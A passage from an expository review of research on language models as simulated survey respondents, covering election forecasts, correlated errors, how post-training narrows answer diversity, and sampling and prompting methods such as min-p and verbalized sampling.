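| A statistical model of people's answers and the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between a person's answers. Correcting the share of simulated respondents who chose each answer helped, but the corrected simulations still left out more people than the simple statistical model did. A simulation can therefore match the overall results for every question and still give its respondents the wrong combinations of answers.

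The statistical methods had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. These methods therefore show what is possible only for a researcher who already has the survey data. The language models also received at most three of a simulated person's earlier answers with each new question. Including all the earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, and some models then did at least as well as independent draws, but none matched the statistical model.

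Three of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced simulated people who resembled typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On ANES, the other three produced many people whose answers were unusually far from those of any real respondent. More varied answers would help those models only if real people held those combinations of answers. More capable models and longer reasoning tended to bring the simulated people closer to typical respondents.

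### The 2026 US midterm elections

Training data may include the results of old surveys and elections, so a model could match those results by recalling them. The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test because researchers could make their forecasts before the results existed.

In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It chose their profiles to match the 2024 election results and recent figures on party support, then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate the probability that each simulated voter would vote for each candidate. The table compares these forecasts, made five weeks before the election, with polling averages from the same day. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

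| Forecast | Typical error in the margin | Average lean | Winners called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points too Republican | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 points | 3.8 points too Republican | 10 of 14 |

The polls did slightly better. The square of the typical error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the remaining errors, so without the lean the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races are too few to show that a difference of this size would recur, and the comparison used preliminary results.

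Verasight sells surveys of human panels, so it has a commercial reason to find that simulated respondents do worse. The forecasts were fixed before the election and the company has published its method, which limits that concern. The simulation also depended on human data for its profiles, so even an equal score would not have shown that a model can do without surveys.

The simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between demographic groups but made them too small. This seems to conflict with Pew's finding that simulated differences are too large. But the two tests covered different questions and models, and Verasight collected probabilities instead of single answers, which avoids turning a 60% chance of "yes" into a definite "yes". As the earlier example showed, a tendency towards common answers can also shrink a difference. Errors were largest among young voters, independents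 and people who had not voted in 2024, whose profiles give the model less information to predict from.

A second test erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters in the House of Representatives elections. They gave the simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then took them through several steps before they chose a candidate. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail had moved the estimate towards the Democrats, and so towards the polls, but it overshot them by 10 points. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated polls by assuming that they always favour the same party.

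### Why more simulated people add little

A poll of 1,000 people is more reliable than a poll of 20 because the errors of different people partly cancel out. Simulated respondents come from the same model, so they may share its errors. If the model makes one respondent too favourable towards immigration, it will probably do the same to others.

The correlation between respondents' errors, ρ, measures how much they share. If each answer has an error variance of σ², the error variance of the average of n answers is

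σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent people, ρ is zero and this is just σ²/n. The number of independent people who would give an equally precise average, called the effective sample size, is therefore

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 simulated people and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. The margins of error below are for a question that divides opinion evenly.

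| Simulated people | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.05 | Margin of error if independent | Actual margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.8 | ±10 points | ±24 points |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | ±3 points | ±22 points |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | ±1 point | ±22 points |

The effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, however many people the researcher simulates. Even a correlation of 0.01 would limit it to 100.

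The correlation of 0.05 in the example is an assumption, but one real result is close to it. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the individual errors had been independent, the overall error would have fallen to roughly 2.2 points. Putting the two reported figures into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.06, although rounding makes this a very rough estimate.

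Kumagae and Kaneko found a similar limit on variety. On part of the World Values Survey, the coverage gap for the three models they tested was still between 1.09 and 1.13 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones. It fell to 1.00 for independent draws from people's answers.

Researchers can't detect shared errors from the simulated data alone. They normally calculate a margin of error from the spread of the answers, which is too small in simulated data. On the death penalty question in Singapore, the average of 2,012 simulated answers with a standard deviation of 0.64 would appear to have a margin of error of ±0.03, but it differed from the human average by 0.69, more than 20 times as much.

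Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal the problem either, because it can give the same wrong result each time. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, explains that the simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without matching people's answers equally well.

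## Does post-training cause the shortfall in simulated surveys, and can it be corrected?

Post-training removes much of the disagreement that simulated respondents should show, but it can also make a model better at estimating what a population thinks. The effect a researcher sees depends largely on whether the model answers many times as individual people or directly estimates the percentage of people who would give each answer.

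### Better on consensus, worse on disagreement

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, compared 45 models on 20 datasets that included opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests. For each question, a model had to predict how the answers of a described group were distributed. The measure of error was total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. If 70% of people choose A over B and a model predicts 80%, the TVD is 0.1. The score compares this error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

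score = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of equal shares)

In this example equal shares have a TVD of 0.2, so the model scores 50. A model that predicts a unanimous A has a TVD of 0.3 and scores −50. (The benchmark divides by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly.)

The best score was 40.8, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten models scored below zero. Those are 2025 results. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested newer models on a different scale, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate:

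worth = average variance of one person's answer / average squared error of the model

On 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the distribution of answers as accurately as a random sample of 23 people would, and GPT-6 Astra as accurately as a sample of 21. Assuming that every answer was equally common was as accurate as a sample of 4. A random sample of 23 people typically misses a 60/40 split by about 10 percentage points, so even these models give rough estimates. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 49 people. Most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

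Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even spread). With two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76% to 24%. Post-training therefore tends to lower the score on questions where a large minority disagrees, which are often the ones survey researchers most want to study.

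Hu and colleagues then divided the average effect into two parts. Post-training lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11, and each unit of entropy was associated with 15.6 more points, so the reduced entropy accounted for a loss of about 1.7 points. With entropy held constant, post-training added 6.5 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following. The net gain was 4.7 points.

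That division is hard to interpret because the researchers used the probability of each answer letter for base models but had post-trained models write out percentages (a verbalized distribution). The 6.5 points therefore include any benefit from the change of method. That benefit may be large, because post-trained models scored much lower, often well below zero, when the researchers used their letter probabilities instead. The 1.7-point loss also concerns written percentages, so it does not measure how much variety disappears when a model answers repeatedly as different people.

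Large post-trained models still had the highest scores. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. Some small models scored lower after post-training, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which fell from 2.6 to −21.4.

### The same models asked in both ways

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave base and post-trained models the same two tasks, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. In one task the models answered as individual interviewees, and in the other they stated what percentage of the whole group chose each answer. The table shows the average error, which counts a miss of two steps on the answer scale twice as much as a miss of one. Giving every answer an equal share produces an error of 0.582.

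| Model | As individuals, base | As individuals, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Every base model was better at answering as individuals, even though the post-trained models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to increase their variety. The two larger post-trained models were better at stating percentages. Base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

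The base models did better than the post-trained models, but still not well. On total variation distance (TVD), which ignores the order of the options, they beat a uniform distribution over the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the strongest current models because their developers don't release the base versions.

### Evidence that training is the cause

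In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and after each stage of it. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, and Ziaei divided the standard deviation of its answers by that of real respondents' answers. This ratio was 1.22 for the base model, 0.59 after SFT, and 0.64 and 0.60 after the two later stages. SFT halved the spread of answers but raised the share of individual answers that matched the real ones by only 0.9 percentage points.

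The base model's answers were more spread out than the human answers, so some of that spread must have been noise. But of the 16 models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, it also came closest to the human distributions of answers.

The most direct test comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the target and 200 replies. They then scaled the changes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had made to an OLMo 2 base model. The TVD was 0.24 with none of the changes, 0.32 with all of them, and 0.41 with the changes scaled up by a quarter.

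Other kinds of further training did not have this effect. A Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the assistant version. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the results show that instruction training itself can damage a model's ability to give answers in set proportions.

Refusal training is a less consistent cause. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, removed refusal behaviour from three models simulating Taiwanese voters. The spread of answers rose slightly in one model and fell in the other two.

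### Different people or one uncertain person?

A simulated population can give a wide spread of answers without containing people who differ. Suppose that in one population, half the people always associate "obligation" with red and the other half always with blue, while in another, each person picks red or blue at random. The overall percentages are the same, but only the first population contains two distinct views. Asking each person twice reveals the difference, because in the first population a person's two answers always match.

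*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) used this idea to compare models with people. In the human data, each person chose a colour for each of 199 words twice, and one person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of different people. The researchers simulated 150 people per model, either by giving the model demographic profiles or raising the temperature. A second experiment estimated how many different concepts of each animal or politician the population held, based on judgements of which of two was more similar to a third.

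None of the ten models matched human diversity on these measures, and models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. In four of the five pairs, the counterpart had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of preference training and excludes any diversity lost earlier to fine-tuning. All ten models had 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024.

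A model simulating a respondent also has to set aside its default opinion when the profile calls for another. The one-sided training experiments by Dierking and colleagues, described earlier, show how a model can lose this ability. The loss occurred with RLHF and DPO as well as SFT, and it grew as the researchers weakened the KL penalty. It appeared later in free writing than in multiple-choice answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. Fixed-option questionnaires may therefore overstate the loss.

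Training the final Llama models to recognise each view raised their success rate from near zero to over 90%, but part of that gain may come from the similar wording of the two tasks. Ordinary post-training is also less one-sided than the training in these experiments, so the experiments identify a possible cause of the shortfall but do not show how much of the shortfall it explains.

### Thin profiles, training text and wording

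Profiles usually contain only a few facts, which may be poor predictors of a person's opinions. Ku and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict Taiwanese survey answers from five demographic facts. It was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always giving the most common answer. Its predictions had only 38% of the human standard deviation, even though it was not a language model and had no post-training.

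A model that always gives its best guess for a profile leaves out the disagreement among people who share that profile. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible guesses would keep about 31% of the human standard deviation. A model that varied its answers to each profile in the same proportions as real people would keep the full spread, however little detail the profiles contained. Limited detail therefore reduces accuracy about individuals, but it narrows the overall spread only when the model also gives the same answer each time. For Nigeria, the most accurate model in the study kept just 11% of the spread, so it lost even some of the variation that could be predicted from the profiles.

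Models may also know less about populations that wrote less of their training text. Bang and colleagues found that the best model's worth fell to between 13 and 17 people on three sets of questions from Africa, Latin America and other parts of the world. Missing knowledge affects the average answer, but the loss of spread seems to have another source. In Ziaei's study, the base model had almost the same spread ratio for five Western countries (1.21) as for seven others (1.22). After SFT, the ratios were 0.81 and 0.43. However, the base model's excess noise could have hidden an existing gap between the two groups, and all the prompts were in English.

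Question wording also matters, because a model may give the same answer every time it sees the same wording. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the profile across 100 simulated people. The total variation distance (TVD) from real Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.36, and the gaps between Democrats and Republicans followed the real ones more closely. Changing only spaces, punctuation and introductory words had almost no effect. More than three-quarters of the error remained, so wording explains at most part of it.

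### Asking for the percentages

Asking the model to state the distribution of answers is the most effective correction for the overall results of a single question. On 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found that the percentages GPT-4o stated had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.22, less than half the 0.46 from simulated individuals. Basing the simulated individuals on profiles of the real respondents did not make the results more accurate. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their TVD was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for simulated individuals.

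Asking a model for percentages improves both the average and the spread, but it doesn't simulate individuals, so the percentages for two questions don't show which people hold both views. The estimates also vary in quality. Bang and colleagues found that a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Combining all 16 models raised the equivalent human sample size only from 23 to 25 people, because the models made similar mistakes.

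A researcher could simulate individual respondents by drawing their answers at random from the stated percentages. This restores the spread, but fewer individual answers match those of the real respondents. If 80% of people give one answer and 20% another, a model that always gives the common answer is right 80% of the time, while random draws in those proportions are right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When Ziaei tried this with GPT-4o on a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the spread returned and accuracy fell by 12 points. Judging a simulated population by accuracy alone therefore favours always giving the most common answer, even though this removes the spread.

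### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey answers also involves a trade-off between accuracy and spread. Ziaei used DPO to fine-tune a post-trained 70-billion-parameter model on real answers to 15 questions and tested it on six others. Individual accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the distributions moved closer to the human ones overall, but the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers.

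Ziaei also tried a reward meant to produce realistic distributions. The reward for each answer was the share of real people who gave it. If people split 60/40, a model that matches this split receives an average reward of 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gives the majority answer receives 0.6. As expected from this difference, training reduced the spread ratio of a smaller model from 0.73 to 0.21.

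Neither result rules out survey training in general. SFT on survey answers should in theory teach a model their proportions, but Ziaei tested the SFT version only at a temperature of zero, where those proportions cannot appear. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports better results for Chiron, a model trained on 63 social science studies. On 15 other studies, Chiron's error in the distribution of responses was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models tested, and it kept a realistic spread. Training on human responses can therefore improve the average and the spread together, if the training method does not favour a single answer.

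### Using answers to other questions

Adding a person's other answers to the profile is the most direct way to improve individual predictions. Ku and colleagues gave language models 28 answers from each respondent in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had them predict 14 more. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, while a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents reached 58.3%.

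Qwen3.5 also kept 84% of the human standard deviation, compared with 72% for the statistical model. The prompts included the population's overall response distributions, which may have helped. Results varied by topic, from 67% on which party was best at improving welfare to 23% on independence or unification with China. The method restores much of the spread in answers and some of the accuracy for individuals, but it beats always choosing the most common answer by only 5.5 points.

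Published totals from the same survey can improve the estimated average. Bang and colleagues put the real results for half of a weekly poll's questions into the prompt and had Claude Fable 5.2 estimate the rest. This raised the worth of its estimates from 31 respondents to about 50. For subgroup estimates, adding the overall result for the same question raised their worth from 27 respondents to 163. Recent results from other polling companies hardly helped, so the gain came mostly from the survey itself rather than from newer information about the world.

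### Letting the model reply freely

Another method is to let the model reply in its own words and then place each reply on the survey's scale, which prevents the model from favouring an option because of its position in a list. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this in their test of individual answers, with a language model as the judge. Free replies did not correct the average or the spread of the post-trained models' answers, and these replies shared 8 to 14 times as much wording as the base models' replies did. The judge's agreement with a human expert was only moderate (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

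### Matching percentages without valid respondents

Companies often validate a simulated panel by comparing its overall percentages with a published survey. Doudkin (2026) has a commercial interest in such panels, but shows in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* why this comparison is not enough. The study used questions that allowed several answers and panels of up to 500 simulated people, each with four demographic facts.

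Across 11 panels in the main comparison, simulated people never chose 66 of the 128 available options. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. When each simulated person instead gave a probability for every option, no option was left at zero, and the overall percentages became more accurate on every question that didn't limit the number of choices. But on a German question that allowed two choices, the probabilities from two models added up to 620% and 760%, while the percentages from real answers added up to 192%.

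Doudkin then asked the same models to estimate the population's percentages directly, without simulating anyone. The average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the panels that selected options, and the direct estimate was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Probabilities from simulated people, adjusted for the limit on choices, had a slightly lower average error of 5.3 points. But since a model can match published percentages without simulating respondents, a match cannot show that simulated respondents behave like the people they represent.

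Unpublished results were a harder test. For three demographic subgroups, copying the national percentages gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the direct estimate and 7.7 for the better of the two panel methods. In a later exploratory analysis of 30 subgroups, the models' probabilities were often too high or too low overall but reflected many of the differences between groups. Correcting them with real results from ten subgroups cut one model's error on the others from 5.1 to 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the national percentages.

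## Can variety be recovered when sampling from a finished model?

Without any new training, users of a finished model can change how it samples words, what the prompt asks for, or which model writes each part of an answer. They can change the prompt even when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and has five possible next words. One of them, "the", would make the sentence ungrammatical.

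| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 76% | 49.6% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| thief | 15% | 22.1% | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| teacher | 5% | 12.7% | 0 | 5.2% |
| candle | 3% | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1% | 5.7% | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 2 makes "river" less dominant, but "the" gains the most in relative terms, becoming nearly six times as likely.

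Top-p and min-p remove unlikely words and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-p keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 90%. Min-p keeps every word that is at least a chosen fraction as likely as the top word. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off here is 3.8%. If the top word had a probability of only 10%, the cut-off would be 0.5%, so min-p allows more words when the model is less certain.

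On their own, both methods make "river" more likely. They can add variety only by making a higher temperature usable, and the temperature also affects which words they remove. If the sampler applies a temperature of T first, a min-p of m keeps any word whose original probability is at least mᵀ times the top word's. With a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, that threshold is only 1% of the top word's probability, so "the" survives. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes both methods as extremely sensitive to temperature.

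### Why more random words bring few new ideas

Temperature affects every word, including those that have no bearing on the idea. Raising it may turn "time is a river" into "time flows like a river", which makes the same comparison in different words.

Errors also accumulate over a sentence. If each word in a 20-word sentence has a 1% chance of being as unsuitable as "the", 18% of sentences will contain at least one such word. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the chance per word to 5.7% and the share of sentences affected to 69%, but reduces the share of rivers only from 76% to 50%.

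In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that assistants' answers to open-ended prompts stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. They attribute part of this similarity to the hidden markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Rios-Sialer cites earlier work in which a higher temperature increased incoherence more than novelty.

### Does min-p increase diversity?

*Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that introduced min-p, reports that the method improves both quality and diversity. Jiang and colleagues tried it on their open-ended prompts with a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer similarities were above 0.9, but 61% were still above 0.8, compared with 79% under their ordinary settings. The two figures appear to count the same thing, and if they do, repetition fell noticeably but remained common. The test changed the temperature and the cut-off method together,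 so we can't tell which helped.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute that min-p has any advantage. They reanalysed the human ratings behind the claim and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, all for ordinary sampling with no cut-off. They then ran 12 tests comparing min-p with ordinary sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% threshold, but only one, on quality, still did after correcting for the number of tests.

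Min-p's average rating was nevertheless higher in all 12 comparisons, so a small benefit remains possible. In a second human study by min-p's developers, min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at other settings, so anyone seeking the best combination of quality and diversity would have had no reason to choose those conditions.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

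Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of adjusting the word probabilities. The user asks the model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. A program then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. If the user needs a set of answers, the program can keep them all and repeat the request until it has enough.

Suppose the reply lists a river at 0.35, a thief at 0.25, a tailor at 0.15, a candle at 0.15 and a glacier at 0.10. The program samples from these listed probabilities instead of the model's own narrow word probabilities, so it will choose the glacier one time in ten, even if the model would almost never produce it when asked for a single metaphor.

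Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, blame mode collapse partly on raters' preference for familiar text. They argue that the answer a model collapses to depends on the request. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, but if the request is for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply contains five different ones. Their proof covers a model that has collapsed completely. It shows that the stated probabilities can match the base model's distribution, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

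A user can also ask the model for only those answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. Lower thresholds generally produced more varied writing. On factual questions with a limited number of valid answers, very low thresholds made results unstable and sometimes produced no answer.

### Writing, dialogue and training data

In the writing tests, nine or ten models continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes. Each task had 100 prompts, and each model gave 30 answers per prompt. Verbalized sampling increased the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes. Differences within each reply do not account for all of this gain, because with five answers per reply, only 60 of the 435 pairs in each set of 30 answers come from the same reply.

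The table also includes a simpler method, asking for a list of answers without probabilities. The distances are averages across the models.

| Measure | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, mean distance | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, mean distance | 22.3% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, mean distance | 30.0% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Poems, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
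| Stories, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, variety rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Valid answers found in 100 attempts | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Students' accuracy in maths | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% |

The row on valid answers covers 40 questions such as "Name a US state". A plain list produced almost all of the gain on these questions and on jokes, probably because a model that can see its earlier answers avoids repeating them. The probabilities mattered more for stories and poems, although the human ratings covered only ten topics and one model per task.

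*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a good list prompt. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers within its first 100 answers when asked to list them all, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B gave 92% and 89%, respectively. A plain list prompt is therefore a good first choice for broad coverage of short answers.

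The dialogue test used real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the person deciding whether to give. At each turn they proposed several replies, and a program chose one. For every donation amount, Zhang and colleagues compared the share of simulated people who gave that amount or less with the share of real people who did, and they took the largest gap as their measure. The gap averaged 39 percentage points with ordinary prompting, 29 with a plain list and 20 with the better version of verbalized sampling. It was 12 for a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

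The simulated group had become much more realistic, but the models' average error in predicting each individual's donation fell by only about 4%. The simulated replies were also harder to read than real people's.

To test synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition-style maths questions with each method. They had another model solve the questions, then fine-tuned three small student models on the questions and solutions. The students averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before fine-tuning. Training on questions from separate requests made them worse, while training on questions from verbalized sampling raised their average to 36.1%. Verbalized sampling beat the plain list in all six combinations of question writer and student, though twice by less than half a percentage point.

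Variety may not explain the whole improvement, because the questions could also have differed in difficulty or correctness. One of the nine example questions in the paper is impossible, since it asks for a line through one corner of a triangle that bisects the angle at a different corner.

### Quality, safety and stronger models

Average quality scores fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by three for stories. Some individual models changed more. GPT-4.1's poems dropped from 68.6 to 63.7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge, so its score for its own poems may be less reliable.

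On 300 factual questions, the model's first or most probable answer was right 33% of the time with verbalized sampling and 31% with ordinary prompting. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused an average of 97.5% with verbalized sampling and 98.2% with ordinary prompting, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The method takes little extra computation when a user needs every answer, but someone who keeps only one of five stories still has to generate all five.

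Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, but their detailed results show this pattern only for poems. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On stories and jokes, the larger model in each pair gained slightly less with the standard prompt. The evidence that larger models keep better quality is stronger, at least for poems. Two more elaborate versions of the prompt, one that asks for reasoning first and one that spreads the request over several turns, sometimes improved both quality and diversity in the larger models.

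### Are the stated probabilities calibrated?

If stated probabilities are calibrated, answers given a probability of 10% should come up 10% of the time in the population the user cares about. Zhang and colleagues checked the stated probabilities against an outside source for only one question. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list every US state with a probability, averaged ten replies, and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, compared with 0.44 when every state was given an equal probability.

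The models therefore contained fairly accurate information about which states people write about most. How often people write about a state is a different measure from how often they would name it when asked. It also differs from how often the models named it under ordinary prompting, which mostly produced a few states such as California and Texas.

For longer texts, the stated numbers are better understood as rough ratings of how typical each text is, because they can't be literal probabilities. If a model gives each of a story's 200 tokens a probability of 60%, the probability of that exact story is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, not 0.10.

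Two other results suggest that precise numbers matter little for variety. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and a measure where lower means more certain, and none was clearly best. In the dialogue test, the most realistic donations came from ignoring the probabilities and choosing among the proposed replies at random, although that version also let the model decide how many replies to propose.

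A survey needs calibrated numbers, though a brainstorming tool can work well without them. The percentages that models stated in the survey experiments described earlier had sizeable errors.

### Changing the prompt or the persona

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request is enough to recover variety. Before seeing any results, they chose five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and one told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Fifteen models answered each version 50 times on each of 12 topics.

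All five rewordings increased diversity on most measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of each model's answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers can't explain this increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the main idea of each answer. Among answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. They did not measure quality, so those unclassified answers might contain original ideas or muddled ones.

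A single persona can also replace one repeated answer with another. If a poet persona always compares time to a moth, its answers differ from the usual ones but not from one another. Using a different prompt for each sample avoids this as long as the prompts lead to different ideas. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists methods that write the prompt in several languages or add random strings to it. Different personas may still not change what matters, as in the earlier maths problems, where the stories changed more than the mathematics. The user also chooses which personas to include and how often, so the proportions among the answers partly reflect that choice.

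### Combining a base model with an assistant

A developer who has both versions of a model can use the base model for variety and the assistant for reliability. In BARE, described earlier, the base model drafts and the assistant edits. The two models can also write a single answer together. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this approach, *Optimizing diversity and quality through base-aligned model collaboration*.

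In a simple version, a program averages the two models' probabilities for each possible next word. If the assistant gives "river" 90% and the base model gives it 20%, the average is 55%. A more selective program could take words from the base model only where many continuations are reasonable, such as after "Time is a", and leave grammar and formatting to the assistant. This would avoid one weakness of a high temperature, which makes every word less predictable, even those that don't affect the idea.

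Averaging the two models' predictions roughly doubles the computation per word and requires keeping both models in memory. The models also need the same set of tokens, which two versions of one model usually have. The larger obstacle is that many commercial developers don't release their base models. A base model has no training in refusing dangerous requests, so letting it help choose words could weaken the assistant's refusals. Developers would have to test the combination for safety separately.

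### Is changing the sampling enough?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss of diversity can't be fixed without further training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a reworded prompt raises measured diversity. The results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues tested a different change, which was only to stop the Think models from writing out their reasoning before answering. Their result is evidence that the reasoning step is not the main cause of the lost diversity, but it doesn't show whether other prompts or sampling methods would help. *PRISM* (2026) cites their work for the more modest claim that training data and learned weights, as well as the sampling method, can affect the loss of diversity.

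Jiang and colleagues' min-p test is similarly limited. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as saying that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", and object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out others. In another version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues call sampling methods an important part of the solution and argue for training changes because users shouldn't have to configure the fix themselves. That argument is reasonable, but a company can also change the prompt for its users.

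The experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that prompting can move a model away from its default answers. The experiment included no base models for comparison, so it can't show how much of the original diversity prompting restored.

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for poems, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's mean distance was 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, it fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. Verbalized sampling therefore avoided most of the further loss from preference training, but not the earlier drop from 45% to 30%. After DPO, it recovered a little over half of the total loss. Some of the base model's extra variety may have come from poor poems, in which case the share of useful variety recovered would be higher.

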